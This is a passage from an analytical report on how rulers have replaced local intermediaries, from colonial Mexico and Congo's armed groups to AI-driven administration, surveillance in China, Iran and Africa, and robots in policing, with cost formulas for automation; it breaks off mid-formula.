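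The change in silver refining described earlier had a different effect, because it gave the Crown better information. Garfias and Sellars add that the Crown then invested in still more information. Over the next 200 years, it placed new royal treasuries in ways that brought mining districts closer to a treasury, relative to other districts. Better information is worth more to a ruler who can dismiss officials, so one improvement of this kind can lead to others.

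Taking power from intermediaries could also make revolt more likely. Garfias and Sellars (2018), in *When State Building Backfires*, study tax centralisation, drought and rebellion in Mexico from the late eighteenth century to the War of Independence. They argue that efforts to strengthen the central state divided local elites from national ones, and that local elites then did less to keep the peace. Equally aggrieved peasants were more likely to revolt where elites were divided, and their revolts were more likely to spread. Garfias and Sellars (2023), in *How State Building Backfires*, extend the argument to other central governments that depend on local elites to keep order. A government that bypasses these elites may collect more revenue but then have to suppress revolts the elites used to prevent.

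### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of Direct Rule* follows 41 armed groups that governed villages in North Kivu, a province in eastern Congo, after 1990. The changes there did not come from new technology. Researchers visited 106 villages in 2015 and asked residents and local experts who had collected taxes, judged disputes and recruited fighters in each year. They recorded 249 episodes in which a group controlled a village for at least a month. The average episode lasted about four years.

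Although the groups were armed, they still delegated a good deal to village chiefs. In 68 per cent of episodes the chief organised collection of the head tax when the group first took over. He administered justice in 23 per cent, and in 25 per cent he held public meetings to persuade villagers that the group was legitimate. Direct and indirect rule often existed side by side, with the chief collecting the head tax while the group's own men charged tolls on the roads.

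The researchers tested whether groups delegated more to powerful chiefs. They measured a chief's power by asking households about his charisma, his management skill and his supernatural abilities, such as control over rain. Because these opinions are subjective, the researchers also predicted his power from more objective facts, including how long he had ruled and whether he was related to the previous chief. By both measures, powerful chiefs were more likely to judge disputes, administer the village and campaign for the group, but there was no clear effect on tax collection.

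Armed groups relied more on a chief who shared the ethnicity of most villagers. They relied less on one who shared the ethnicity of most of their fighters, presumably because he had less legitimacy to add to their own. Foreign or foreign-backed groups used chiefs to campaign for them in 35 per cent of episodes, compared with 10 per cent for popular militias. They also used chiefs to recruit fighters ten times as often as popular militias did.

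The shift to direct rule over time varied by task. Groups took over justice from chiefs, but chiefs kept collecting the head tax while groups added their own tolls and charges on mills and markets. Chiefs campaigned for the groups much less often, and the groups did not replace those campaigns with their own. These comparisons follow each group over time in the same village, so lasting differences between groups cannot explain the trend.

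The researchers attribute this shift to learning and growing legitimacy, but they inferred the learning from the change in how groups ruled and did not measure it directly. A group might also have tightened its military hold over the years, or the chief might have lost respect by working with the group. In an earlier war, many people regarded chiefs who collaborated with a foreign-backed rebel movement as traitors.

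The data also have weaknesses. Villagers had to remember events from up to 25 years earlier. To reduce mistakes, the researchers used timelines of known events, compared several accounts, and relied more on reported changes than on exact levels. They considered only villages with a mine or cash crops and dropped those too dangerous to visit. Estimates for later years depend on the few groups that lasted that long. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

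Congo's own government had less success removing chiefs. President Mobutu tried to abolish customary authority by decree in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but widespread resistance forced him to give up. The state then ran strategic and profitable regions itself and often left others to their chiefs. Mobutu had an army and a national bureaucracy, so local experience and legitimacy may have mattered more than the size of the ruler's administration.

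### What the intermediaries still supplied

Rulers might be expected to displace intermediaries more often when governing becomes cheaper than when force does, and much of this history supports that idea. The Spanish Crown used silver records to learn what each mining district produced, and armed groups in Congo apparently learned to do work they had left to chiefs. In both places the ruler came to depend less on intermediaries. Machine guns in Africa and aircraft in Iraq made force cheaper, but the African chiefs and the Iraqi king remained as intermediaries.

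Mexico's population collapse fits less neatly. It reduced the danger of revolt and did little to help the Crown administer anything, yet the *encomenderos* lost their districts. This was probably because defence was one of the main services they provided, and the Crown now needed less of it. In Iraq, Britain still needed Faisal because aircraft couldn't supply a government that Iraqis might accept. An intermediary is therefore most at risk when the change that makes rule cheaper also removes the need for the particular service he provides. On this view, Iraq is the closer precedent for drones and armed robots, and Mexico's silver records are closer for automated surveillance.

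That explanation comes from these cases, so they cannot also test it. There are only four, and the evidence varies in quality. Garfias and Sellars could compare more than a hundred districts, but Iraq is a single case in which a revolt, a mandate and a Turkish threat coincided, so their effects are hard to separate.

Existing legal title or physical control may explain the pattern equally well. Spain already claimed sovereignty over Mexico, and the Congolese groups already occupied the villages, so neither had to take over a recognised foreign state. Britain's position in Iraq was closer to that of a power choosing between informal control and annexation, and Britain chose less direct control.

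India is another reason not to generalise from four cases. Railways and telegraph lines spread across the country from the 1850s and helped Britain administer it and move troops. Britain had been annexing princely states, including Awadh in 1856, which helped provoke a great rebellion in 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and territory, and Britain largely stopped annexing their states. The princes still ruled about two-fifths of the land when the British left in 1947, even though railways and telegraph lines had made it steadily easier to replace them with direct rule.

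## How much administration and surveillance can AI take over, and at what price?

The Spanish Crown replaced intermediaries in Mexico's mining districts once it could tell from silver records what those districts produced. AI systems that keep registers, assess taxes and watch people could give a ruler similar information about a whole population. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, argues that AI costs substantially less than older methods of surveillance and helps rulers who cannot trust their subordinates. Governments already use AI for much of this work, but they usually keep people to check the results, and those people can cost more than the computing.

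### Registers, taxes, cases and orders

Registering people is probably the administrative task that software has taken over most fully. India has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people in Aadhaar, a database of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The system compares each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, which clerks could not do, and staff review the uncertain matches. Problems tend to arise later, when people have to prove who they are. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested fingerprint checks at ration shops in a large randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand. The checks did little to reduce theft of grain, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits.

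France uses AI to register property for tax. From 2021 its tax authority ran software over aerial photographs of nine departments to find undeclared swimming pools. It found more than 20,000, worth about €10 million in extra tax, and the government then extended the scheme to the rest of the country. Early in the trial the French press reported an error rate of 30 per cent, partly because the software mistook solar panels for pools. Tax officials therefore checked the software's findings before sending any bills.

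Photographs can show a pool but usually not income. Tax authorities in rich countries can assess income automatically because employers and banks send them records. Where most people work for cash, AI has far fewer records to use, and a ruler would first have to make people use bank accounts or digital payments. Collectors in French West Africa resorted to a poll tax for similar reasons.

Governments have been more cautious about letting software decide cases. China's Supreme People's Court has promoted AI for years, but in 2022 it told courts that AI could assist judges and must not decide cases in their place. Australian officials used to look into apparent welfare overpayments before raising a debt, but a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran until 2019, billed people without that check. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year to calculate whether they had been overpaid.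 Many recipients had worked for only part of the year, so their debts were wrong. The government later repaid or cancelled about A$1.7 billion that it had claimed from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI, but an AI system could apply a mistaken assumption just as widely.

A human check does little good if the official can't tell why the software picked out a case. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for review, and foreign nationality raised a claimant's risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who received these cases got no explanation of the score.

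AI is already a common tool for drafting. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Users wrote emails and summaries faster, but some did worse at data analysis. Both trials used models that are now old, and published evaluations generally lag well behind the newest systems.

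Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that drafting can carry more power than it seems to. Officials often find it easier to approve a polished draft than to check the records behind it. The official still signs the order, but the AI system that chose the evidence and set out the options has made most of the decision. Niu compares this with Tang dynasty China, where emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gained the authority to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent.

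Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries, those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These governments may deal with failures out of public view, or they may just have fewer of them. Counting public incidents does not show which explanation is right.

Inspection agencies mostly use AI to choose where to send inspectors. Chicago's health department built a model to predict which restaurants would have serious hygiene violations, though it still needed inspectors to check the kitchens. In a two-month test in 2014, inspectors would have found those violations about a week sooner on average if they had visited restaurants in the model's order.

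### What a copied administrator costs

A colonial government had to recruit, train and pay every administrator it sent out. With AI, the big expense comes once, in training the model. Its owner can then run one copy or a million, and each extra copy costs only the computing power it uses. A rough formula gives the cost of handling one case:

Cost per case = F ÷ N + c + r × h

F is the cost of setting up the system and connecting it to government records, and N is the number of cases it handles. The computing for one case costs c. Officials review a share r of the cases, and each review costs h.

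Suppose, with invented figures, that an official paid $30 an hour spends half an hour on each case, at a cost of $15. An AI system costs $10 million to set up and handles 10 million cases, or $1 a case. Computing adds 50 cents, and having officials review one case in five adds $3. The total is $4.50 a case, a saving of 70 per cent. Making computing 90 per cent cheaper would reduce the total only to $4.05, whereas making the system reliable enough for officials to review one case in fifty would reduce it to $1.80.

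The cost per case is also higher in smaller territories. One with only 100,000 cases would pay $100 a case for the same set-up, far more than the officials cost. A ruler could avoid this by reusing a system built elsewhere, but only as far as the two places had similar laws, languages and records.

People disagree about how fast the computing itself is getting cheaper. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer. By another Epoch estimate from that year, they used about eight times as many tokens per question as other models. What a government pays for a finished piece of work depends on all of this:

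Cost per completed task = p × n ÷ s

Here p is the price per token, n is the number of tokens per attempt, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. If p falls by a factor of ten and n rises by a factor of eight, an attempt becomes only 20 per cent cheaper. If s also rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the cost of a completed task halves. The formula applies only if somebody can tell when an attempt has failed, so the cost of review must be added back.

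Much of the disagreement about price is over whether to hold performance constant. Epoch's estimate does, while firms that complain of rising bills have often moved to stronger models and harder work. Epoch's approach is the better guide for routine administration, because reading a birth certificate doesn't get harder from year to year. Catching tax evaders might get harder, since they can use AI too.

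Long tasks are harder to automate than short ones because mistakes add up. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for systems that notice and correct their own mistakes, but tests have shown a similar pattern. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, could complete about half of software tasks that took a skilled person an hour, and 80 per cent of those that took about fifteen minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but an administration that needs to be right nearly every time will still have to give them shorter tasks than their headline results suggest, or pay someone to check their work at intervals.

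### Censors and their software

China has the most experience with automated surveillance. Microphones at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which the colleague never received. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, so he is not neutral. He calls China's AI systems powerful, but most of his essay is about their weaknesses.

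Chinese platforms once relied on human censors, who could not keep up as the number of internet users passed a billion. AI now screens text, images and video first, and people make the final decision, especially in ambiguous cases. The surveillance systems that China exports divide the work in a similar way, according to leaked documents cited by Law. The software flags suspicious users or traffic, and analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. Chinese rules also require human review of politically sensitive functions in some AI services, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

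In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells commercially, and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. It was strongest at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A government that bought it to save money on censors would also learn a lot about who was writing what, which may be worth more than the savings.

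### Cameras, arrests and protests in China

The earliest good evidence on how digital surveillance affects government spending is about databases and cameras that predate today's AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that people hide their opinions from a dictator. Because the dictator cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly dissatisfied, he spends money on welfare and public services for everyone to keep the mildly dissatisfied from joining the opponents. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

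Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police project that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu used budgets from 1994 to 2007 to compare how spending changed in the two groups' counties. Counties with a finished system increased public security spending by 3.6 per cent more than the others on one method and 11.6 per cent more on another, which he treats as the lower and upper limits of the effect.

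The second phase added street cameras, which reached 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves between 2008 and 2012. An average county had 0.13 political prisoners a year, and counties that got the cameras had about 0.1 more, nearly doubling the number. There was still an increase when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap had closed. Local governments may have already arrested most dissidents by then, or people may have learned to avoid the cameras, but Xu's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

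In counties with the first-phase system, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less. Because Xu's comparison holds total spending constant, it shows that counties moved money from welfare to policing but cannot show whether they became cheaper to govern.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same title as Cao, Li and Yue's, combined Chinese procurement contracts with a database of unrest drawn from news reports. The data covered 9,267 events and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

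To find out whether the AI worked, the researchers could not just compare places that had it with places that did not, because unrest was one reason for buying it. They used the weather instead. Certain conditions make protest more likely, and nobody in the police controls them. The researchers estimated, in simplified form:

Unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + prefecture effect + quarter effect

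"AI" is the stock that the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how far conditions favoured protest. The coefficient b was 0.92, so favourable weather did bring more protest. The coefficient c was −0.23, so the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller in a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI than average. AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other government departments did not reduce unrest either, which suggests that the result comes from policing and not from generally better government.

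The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a halving. The purchases were also not random, although the researchers checked several other explanations. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Police forces that bought AI surveillance technology hired fewer people over the following year, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. This is some of the best direct evidence that AI replaces surveillance labour. Xu, by contrast, found that security budgets rose. The two results come from different periods and technologies, but both could hold if police spent their savings on watching more people. Law writes that it is still unclear whether AI has reduced China's overall spending on domestic security, which a Taiwanese defence institute estimated at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more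 than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. So far, cheaper surveillance has led to more surveillance, and nobody has shown that it made the Chinese state cheaper to run.

Beraja and colleagues also found that these contracts helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software. It was also three times as likely to start exporting.

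### African governments as customers

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese systems for watching public spaces, according to a report by Britain's Institute of Development Studies described in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026). Nigeria alone has spent more than $470 million on facial recognition and number-plate readers, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). That is about $2 per Nigerian.

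An earlier Institute of Development Studies release, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), gave an annual figure for five countries that looks much higher. That figure covered all kinds of digital surveillance, from American, British, European and Israeli suppliers as well as Chinese ones, so the two totals do not show a trend.

The purchases show that fairly poor governments can afford the equipment. It is less clear whether it does what they bought it for. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, the Moroccan journalist Bencherif reports that the institute's researchers found little evidence that crime had fallen, but found cameras clustered where opposition parties organise and where protests have taken place. He argues that AI is lowering the cost of authoritarian control. His most persuasive point is that many African states have collected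 tax, telephone and bank records for decades without enough staff to read them, and AI can search them in seconds.

Local governments bought these systems, often with Chinese finance, to control their own populations. If the systems work, they make those governments better at keeping order, and so more useful to any foreign power that wants to work through them.

### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main objection to AI policing is what they call the calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and provoke resentment, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

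The dilemma is severe because real threats are so rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

(b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of threats in the population, t is the chance of flagging a real threat, and f is the chance of flagging an innocent person. With b at 0.00001, t at 0.99 and f at 0.01, the answer is about 0.1 per cent. The system catches nearly all ten threats and also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

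The first row below is their example. The others are variations on it with invented rates.

| Target, per million people | Chance of flagging a target (t) | Chance of flagging anyone else (f) | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share rightly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 threats | 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 threats, more accurate system | 99% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 threats, same system with a higher threshold | 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
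| 100,000 people who under-report income | 99% | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for a given level of accuracy, but accuracy can improve. If false alarms fell a hundredfold, as in the second row, the police would have 100 innocent people to investigate instead of 10,000.

The last row matters more for administration. An accuracy of 99 per cent is nearly useless for finding ten dissidents but works well for finding tax evaders, because there are so many more of them. The calibration dilemma is therefore a strong objection to automated prediction of revolt but a weak one to automated tax collection. Similarly, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of somebody the police already suspect, but they doubt its ability to find unknown opponents among millions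 of people.

Human review can catch false alarms, but it slows enforcement. In a country of 100 million people, a scan that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce a million false alarms. At an hour each, reviewing them would occupy about 600 officials for a year. If the government repeated the scan every week and got fresh alarms each time, it would need about 30,000 officials. A large police state could afford that, but it would lose much of the saving that made AI attractive.

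A second AI system could do some of the reviewing. If it were also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce 10,000 false alarms to 100. But two systems that use the same telephone records will probably be wrong about the same people.

More capable AI would also need a way to learn from its mistakes, and on this point the objection is harder to answer. A tax audit eventually shows whether someone hid income, but when the police detain a supposed organiser and no protest follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one or arrested the wrong person. Bencherif describes how a weak legal system can treat the alarm itself as proof. A government in that position may never find out how accurate its system is.

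Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why better AI will not be enough. First, people adapt by inventing coded language, leaving their phones at home or talking face to face. Faster retraining would help with new slang, but not with conversations that leave no digital record. Second, officials adapt. Those whose careers depend on stability may hide incidents, while others exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and firms that sell the systems overstate how well they work. Central government could avoid some of this by using AI to read local records directly, but not if local officials had already falsified them.

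Their main example fits the argument less well. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. This was deliberate abuse rather than a prediction error, so even a perfectly accurate system would not have prevented it. The nationwide protests that November were mostly about lockdowns, but they show that a state with very extensive surveillance can still fail to prevent protests in many cities at once.

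Inaccurate surveillance can also deter people, as long as they believe they might be watched. In experiments summarized in an abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital surveillance discouraged political participation. He concluded that it can expand quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it. This counts against Anastasopoulos and Lian's expectation of a backlash, at least while few people know of anyone wrongly flagged. They reply that the fear depends on a bluff, which fails once people see the system make mistakes. A newer study by Chen and Zhan, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, partly supports them. It argues that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

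### What censorship does to the data

Repression may also degrade the data that AI learns from, which Yang calls the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so a censorship system gets fewer examples of the criticism it is meant to detect. Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, Yang finds that the system becomes less accurate as repression increases. The drop is especially large during political crises, when a government most needs the system to work.

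Adding more data does not easily fix this. Text from freer countries helps because people there criticise the Chinese government openly, so *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data from democracies as valuable to repressive AI. Law thinks the benefit is limited because political slang on Chinese platforms differs from what people write on X or Facebook. He adds that studies simulating the use of outside data found that it did not make up for the bias in domestic data.

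Better AI should help most with recognising criticism. A model that can use context and was trained on a wide range of Chinese text needs fewer examples of each new pun or euphemism than an older system that learned from lists of deleted posts. Yang's result may therefore weaken as models improve, but testing this would require repeating his experiment with newer ones. Some protests would still give AI very little text to analyse, such as those in 2022 where people held up blank sheets of paper.

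Finding out what people believe is a separate task, and more capable AI helps much less with it. If everyone in a district praises the government online, a better model can't reliably tell which of them mean it. Rulers faced this problem long before AI. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) notes that some authoritarian governments run opinion polls for officials only, or set up petition systems, to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

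Partly competitive elections can also inform a ruler about discontent. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a formal model to show how a very repressive ruler loses this information. He then has to choose between mobilising his forces against a threat that may not exist and doing nothing about one that may. Elections that reveal some discontent ease this problem, and the model suggests that they can let him repress more. A ruler could combine AI with such methods, but he would have to tolerate some open disagreement to get the information.

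The data problem would be slightly different for a foreign ruler. If it took over a country that had been fairly free, it might acquire years of candid messages and posts, which would make its systems accurate at first. But those messages and posts would contain little about the new regime, and once people learned to keep quiet about it, newer data would be less candid.

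## Can machines replace soldiers, police and local collaborators?

A ruler whose software has identified a tax evader or a protester still has to collect the tax or make the arrest. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that "seeing is not enforcing". Autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The title borrows a logistics term for the final stretch of a delivery, to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive part.

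Lian claims that machine surveillance doesn't make people obey, and that human enforcers may refuse orders. These claims need separate evidence, because a regime might need many thousands of armed men and find nearly all of them loyal.

### Cameras and gunmen in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police detained her over her dress, and months of protest followed. The authorities later relied more on electronic surveillance. *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (Center for Human Rights in Iran, 2025) describes the system in Isfahan province. Police used cameras, devices that detect nearby mobile phones, and readers that pick up identity card numbers at close range. They matched this data with government and telephone records, and officials reported sending tens of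 thousands of warning texts.

Many women went unveiled anyway. Reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that 70 per cent of Iranian women do not follow the dress rules. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) found that the morality police had disappeared from the streets by December 2025 and the warning texts had stopped. Defiance was still widespread in August 2026, according to CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026). Parliament had approved a much tougher law in 2024, with more surveillance and escalating penalties, but the Supreme National Security Council halted it.

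The cameras could identify unveiled women, but people still had to punish them. In Isfahan, camera operators passed women's locations to agents in the field. Iran's morality directorate claimed to have 80,000 trained field operatives, yet Iran International describes officers at Tehran airport checkpoints looking away as bareheaded women walked past. This may be the shirking Lian has in mind, or the officers may have been doing what their superiors wanted. The government was dealing with war and an economic crisis and had good reason to fear another uprising. The halted law suggests that at least part of the restraint came from the top.

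The government also made business owners enforce the rules. The Center for Human Rights in Iran counted at least 50 cafes, restaurants, shops and wedding halls that the authorities closed between late June and early October 2025 for serving unveiled women. Eleven were in the small city of Borujerd and only five in Tehran. A cafe owner who could lose his business had a strong reason to turn unveiled women away, which made him an unwilling collaborator. Tehran's police also placed undercover agents in cafes and at concerts. So in Iran, electronic surveillance supplemented human enforcers rather than replacing them.

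The uprising of January 2026 was a much harder test. Protests over the collapse of the currency began on 28 December and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet and telephones. According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), special police units, the Revolutionary Guards, the Guards' volunteer militia (the Basij) and plainclothes agents moved to the protest sites. Witnesses saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) quotes eyewitnesses in provincial cities who attributed most of the killing on 8 and 9 January to the Guards and the Basij. The commander of the special police denied that the police had fired on protesters.

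The Mission cites an estimate of more than 7,000 dead, including at least 200 members of the security forces. The government's figure is 3,117. By mid-February the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people, according to a human rights organisation the Mission considers credible.

This repression took a lot of labour. A deputy interior minister said that more than 400 cities were involved, according to The Independent's *Scale of Iran's nationwide protests and bloody crackdown come into focus*. Men fired from rooftops, chased people on motorcycles, raided houses at night, searched hospitals for the wounded and guarded detainees in warehouses. Cameras can help with some of this work. After the 2022 protests, the authorities used street cameras to identify and arrest demonstrators, as the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran’s High-Tech War on Women* describes. But surveillance did not prevent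 the uprising, and the government needed armed men to end it.

Most of those men appear to have obeyed, and none of these accounts describes large-scale refusal. The Iranian case is therefore stronger evidence for Lian's claim that rulers still need enforcers than for his claim that enforcers are unreliable.

Iran's government may still have worried that its own forces would refuse to fire. Nearly 5,000 Iraqi militiamen crossed the border to help with the crackdown, according to an Iraqi security source cited in Iran International's *Thousands of Iraqi militiamen joined Iran crackdown* (2026). Iraq's government denied this, according to IntelliNews' *Iraq denies reports of militias crossing border to support Iranian authorities* (2026). An analyst quoted in Fox News' *Opposition group claims protesters have taken over 2 cities in Iran* called such foreign militias a possible "failsafe", because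 they would fire on Iranians if other Iranians would not. Armed robots would appeal to a ruler for the same reason, since they have no relatives among the protesters.

### Police recruitment in Xinjiang

China's government expanded surveillance and policing together in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) studied official advertisements for police jobs there. Most of the growth in recruitment came from assistant police, a lower grade that had traditionally paid badly. These jobs now offered high salaries and required little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. The state was paying Uyghurs to police other Uyghurs, and Zenz and Leibold argue that the jobs were also a way to keep the region stable.

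Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State* reports that after riots in 2009, Xinjiang added nearly 90,000 police officers and increased its public security budget by 356 per cent. A later Jamestown Foundation article estimates that the region was setting up 7,500 "convenience police stations", small posts throughout its towns. The region was advertising for about 12 assistants per station, or about 90,000 in total, which is one for every 270 of its roughly 24 million inhabitants.

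The surveillance system gave these officers more work. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that Xinjiang's police used. Each time the central system flagged somebody, for example for using an unusual amount of electricity, the app sent an officer to question that person and enter the answers.

Job advertisements show how many posts a government offered but not how many it filled, and these advertisements date from a time when the technology was less capable. Elsewhere in China, Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition. The difference probably has a lot to do with what the government wanted. In Xinjiang it was detaining people on a huge scale, which requires guards, escorts and interrogators even when the cameras are good.

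### What drones and robots can do

Machines already do a large share of the killing in war. The typical weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into its target. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

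The table gives rough figures for machines that armies and police were using or testing around 2025. The prices leave out training, spare parts and losses.

| Machine | Typical work | Price | Time on one battery | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | Hitting a vehicle or a few soldiers | $400–500 | 10–20 minutes, one way | Crew of two to four |
| Police quadcopter | Watching a scene, following a suspect | $10,000 and up | About 40 minutes | Usually one pilot |
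| Four-legged robot (Boston Dynamics' Spot) | Inspecting suspicious objects and buildings | $75,000 and up | About 90 minutes | One operator, with police nearby |
| Small humanoid (Unitree's G1) | Research, shows, trial patrols | $16,000 and up | About two hours | Staff on hand |

Most of these machines still need at least one person each, though software is starting to reduce that number. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using software that let drones coordinate an attack, so that three people could run a mission that would otherwise have taken nine.

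Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but some have machine guns. One Ukrainian unit claimed that an armed robot had held a position for 45 days, with maintenance about every two days. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. The machines got the soldiers to leave their position and walk to the Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner.

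Police robots do less. In 2023 New York's police leased a wheeled robot to patrol the Times Square subway station for about $9 an hour, well below the minimum wage. But an officer had to accompany it, so it saved no labour, and the police withdrew it within months. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply humanoid robots for border crossings in Guangxi. Their planned tasks included guiding travellers, patrolling and moving goods, which are all easier than arresting somebody who resists.

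Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that AI will strengthen authoritarian governments by automating violence as well as surveillance. Evidence from Ukraine supports this for killing. But most police work is more delicate, such as searching a house, separating two neighbours, seizing a cow for unpaid tax or taking a suspect to a cell alive. So far, machines have made massacre cheaper than ordinary policing, but a ruler who wants taxes and exports from a territory needs ordinary policing more.

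That could change if humanoid robots improve. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life. Mass production might bring this below $1. The report adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

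The saving also depends on whom the robot replaces. Keeping one post staffed all week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people who each work 40. If a local constable earns $300 a month (an invented figure), the post costs about $15,000 a year. Using a robot instead would cost about $158,000 a year at $18 an hour, or under $9,000 at $1 an hour. Robots would have to compete on cost with locally recruited soldiers as well as with better-paid soldiers from the ruling country.

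### How many people an occupation needs

In 1995 James Quinlivan, a RAND Corporation analyst, compared the size of security forces with the populations they controlled. A quiet country needed only a few security personnel per thousand inhabitants. American police forces had a little over two per thousand, and so did the American constabulary in Germany after the Second World War. Britain had about 20 per thousand in Malaya and in Northern Ireland. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual adopted 20 per thousand as a minimum.

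The figure of 20 troops per thousand residents is a rule of thumb. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War and found no threshold at which success became likely. More troops helped somewhat, but many governments won with far fewer than 20 per thousand and others lost with more. The American occupation of the Dominican Republic managed with two or three marines per thousand, plus a local constabulary.

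Still, the rule helps to show what robots would have to replace. A restless country of 10 million people would need 200,000 soldiers and police. If all of them stood guard in turns, they could fill about 48,000 posts around the clock. With machines, the requirements would be

Operators = posts × 4.2 ÷ m

Machines = posts × (w + c) ÷ w

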